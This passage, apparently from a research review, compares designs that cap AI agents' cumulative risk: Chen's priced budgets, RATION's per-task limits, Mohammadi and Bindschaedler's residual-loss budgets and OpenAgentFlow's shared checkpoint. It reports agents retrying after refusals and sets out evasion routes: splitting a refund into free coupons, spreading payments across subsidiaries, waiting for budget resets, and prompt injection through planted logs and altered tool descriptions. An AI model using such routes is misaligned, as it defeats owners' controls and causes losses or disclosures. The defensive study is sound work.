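price = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes a safer alternative

The software deducts a cautious estimate of an action's price from a budget. If the budget is too small, the software asks a person or takes a safer alternative that the contract fixed in advance. For example, the agent can draft a payment for approval instead of making it, or log a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out. This is more useful to the agent than a plain refusal, because the work is ready when the person looks at it.

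Chen's database tests show that a budget used as the only control permits any disastrous action that fits within it. Deleting a table required roughly 6,400 units of budget. In 360 replayed runs, no agent with a budget of 6,250 deleted a table, but agents with a budget of 6,500 did so in 53% of runs. The average loss rose from $227 to $947, about the same as with no control.

The same could happen to the purchasing company. A single order of $480,000 would be charged $249,600, which fits an unused budget of $250,000. Only the $50,000 cap on each order prevents it. A company therefore needs a per-action limit as well as a cumulative one.

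In a smaller live test, three AI models worked on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, Chen's software prevented all the losses in all 30 runs. The agents often kept trying after a refusal, averaging 1 to 2.4 further priced requests depending on the model and the task. The limit held because the agents never had the database password and could act only through the software.

Chen also tested splitting. The software priced a $500 refund at 675 and blocked it under a budget of 500. But coupons of up to $50 were free, so an agent could give the same customer ten of them and pay out the same $500. The solution was to add up everything that one merchant gives one customer over a rolling period, and to price the total *E* at

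1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50.

Ten coupons now count as 1.5 × 450 = 675 against the budget of 500, the same as the single refund. With the new formula alone, the software would still approve seven coupons, worth $350, before blocking the eighth, because the first counts as zero and each later one adds 75. Chen therefore has the software calculate the total for the whole set before paying any of it. That works if the agent submits the ten coupons together, but not if it requests them one at a time over an afternoon, because the software can't calculate the total in advance.

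Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves the general result. If Φ(*E*) is the price of a running total *E*, each action costs the increase in Φ that it causes. Summed over any series of actions, the intermediate values cancel:

total price = Φ(final *E*) − Φ(starting *E*)

The total depends only on where the series starts and ends, so splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't reduce it. But the proof holds only within one boundary, which Chen defines by legal entity, rolling period, type of action and currency. It doesn't cover an agent that splits a payment between two subsidiaries or asks another company's agent to make half of it. The contract has to explicitly require that such actions be added together, for example by treating companies under common control as one.

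Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe Chen's method as covering one agent's run at a time. That is accurate for the tests, which gave each run or scenario its own budget. But Chen's design also lets several agents share one budget without spending the same money twice, so a company could set one boundary for all its agents. Nobody has tested whether the prices would still be adequate when losses are linked.

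### Limits for each task

RATION combines its thresholds from past runs with limits from the user's request, such as "send at most three emails". For each task, it keeps separate counts of all tool calls, the calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. These counts can reveal harm that checks on individual actions miss. For example, a planted log entry can make an agent restart a service over and over. The agent is allowed to restart the service, but constant restarts keep it offline.

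Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four sets of tasks. On the hardest, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of their users' tasks while under attack. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

They also added the controls one at a time on a set of open-ended tasks, which helps to separate the effect of cumulative limits from the rest:

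| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| The user's limits on totals as well | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| A list of permitted tools as well | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Thresholds from past runs as well | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits on totals more than halved the remaining attacks, with no apparent downside for the user. The thresholds from past runs stopped most of the rest but also interrupted some legitimate work. In a separate test on telecom tasks, attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. They did this by changing the agent's tool descriptions, which Du and colleagues had assumed were trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

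RATION would probably not have helped the purchasing company. Each agent placed ordinary orders that fitted its task, and RATION does not keep a total across tasks. It is better suited to catching one agent behaving unusually than fifty agents behaving normally at the same time.

| Design | What it adds up | Over which agents | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Cautious estimates of residual loss | All the owner's agents | Refuses, or asks a person |
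| *The Controllability Trap* | Scores for irreversibility | One agent, and its group | Pauses for a person |
| Chen | Cautious estimates of added risk | Any agents inside the contract's boundary | Takes a safer alternative, or asks a person |
| Du and colleagues | Separate counts and amounts | One agent on one task | Blocks the call, or tells the agent to reconsider |

### Harms that share no unit

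A purchasing fleet is a convenient example because its losses are all in dollars. Agents can also cause harm by disclosing records or interrupting a service, and a company could try to convert these harms into dollars and keep a single total. Suppose it counts each disclosed customer record as $100. An agent that buys nothing could then disclose 2,500 records within a $250,000 budget, even though the company would never have agreed to that.

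Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest using a separate budget for each kind of harm, though they didn't simulate this. For example, a company might allow $250,000 of residual loss, ten disclosed records and 30 minutes of interrupted service a day. The agents then couldn't disclose more records just because they had lost less money. But they could come close to all three limits on the same day, and the company might find that combination intolerable. The company could add a rule that a person must decide on further actions once any two budgets are more than half used.

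Some disclosures can't be measured as a running total. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent that emails the report to a customer. Each step is routine for the agent that takes it, and only the last one discloses anything. A limit on the number of emails wouldn't catch the disclosure, because the sales agent sends only one.

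Their system sends every agent's actions through a shared checkpoint, which records sensitive values when an agent reads them and looks for the same values in later messages. It can therefore block the sales agent's email even if that agent has no information about where the figures came from. On 1,220 test cases, the system caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 2% of safe ones. Because it has to record data when an agent first reads it, it would miss payroll figures obtained outside the checkpoint. It might also fail to recognise the figures if the finance agent had combined them into averages.

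### Choosing the period

An attacker can wait for the budget to reset. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a campaign spread over three periods, 72% of it got through.

The obvious remedy is a second budget for all three periods together, but its size is hard to choose. When tried, a budget of 1.5 times the tolerance either stopped the agents' work or made no difference. Routine orders alone typically use about 85% of each period's budget, so they would exhaust this longer budget about three quarters of the way through the second period. A budget of three times the tolerance would never run out before the separate ones did. A longer budget can catch a slow campaign only if it is slightly larger than normal use, which must therefore be steady and well known.

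A daily reset also makes little sense if the risk lasts longer than a day. Suppose the agents use the whole $250,000 on Monday for goods that the company will not sell until Friday. If the ledger resets each morning, they could use another $250,000 every day, and by Thursday evening the charges for unsold goods could total $1 million.

The company could instead keep each charge on the ledger until it has sold or returned the goods, as with the exit costs of active contracts. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design can return a charge after a successful refund, though their simulation left this out. The budget would then have no fixed period, and agents would regain room to buy only as the company's exposure fell. If the goods sold slowly, agents might be unable to order anything for weeks without a person's approval. The company would also need reliable evidence of each sale, from its sales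 records rather than from the agent requesting more purchases.
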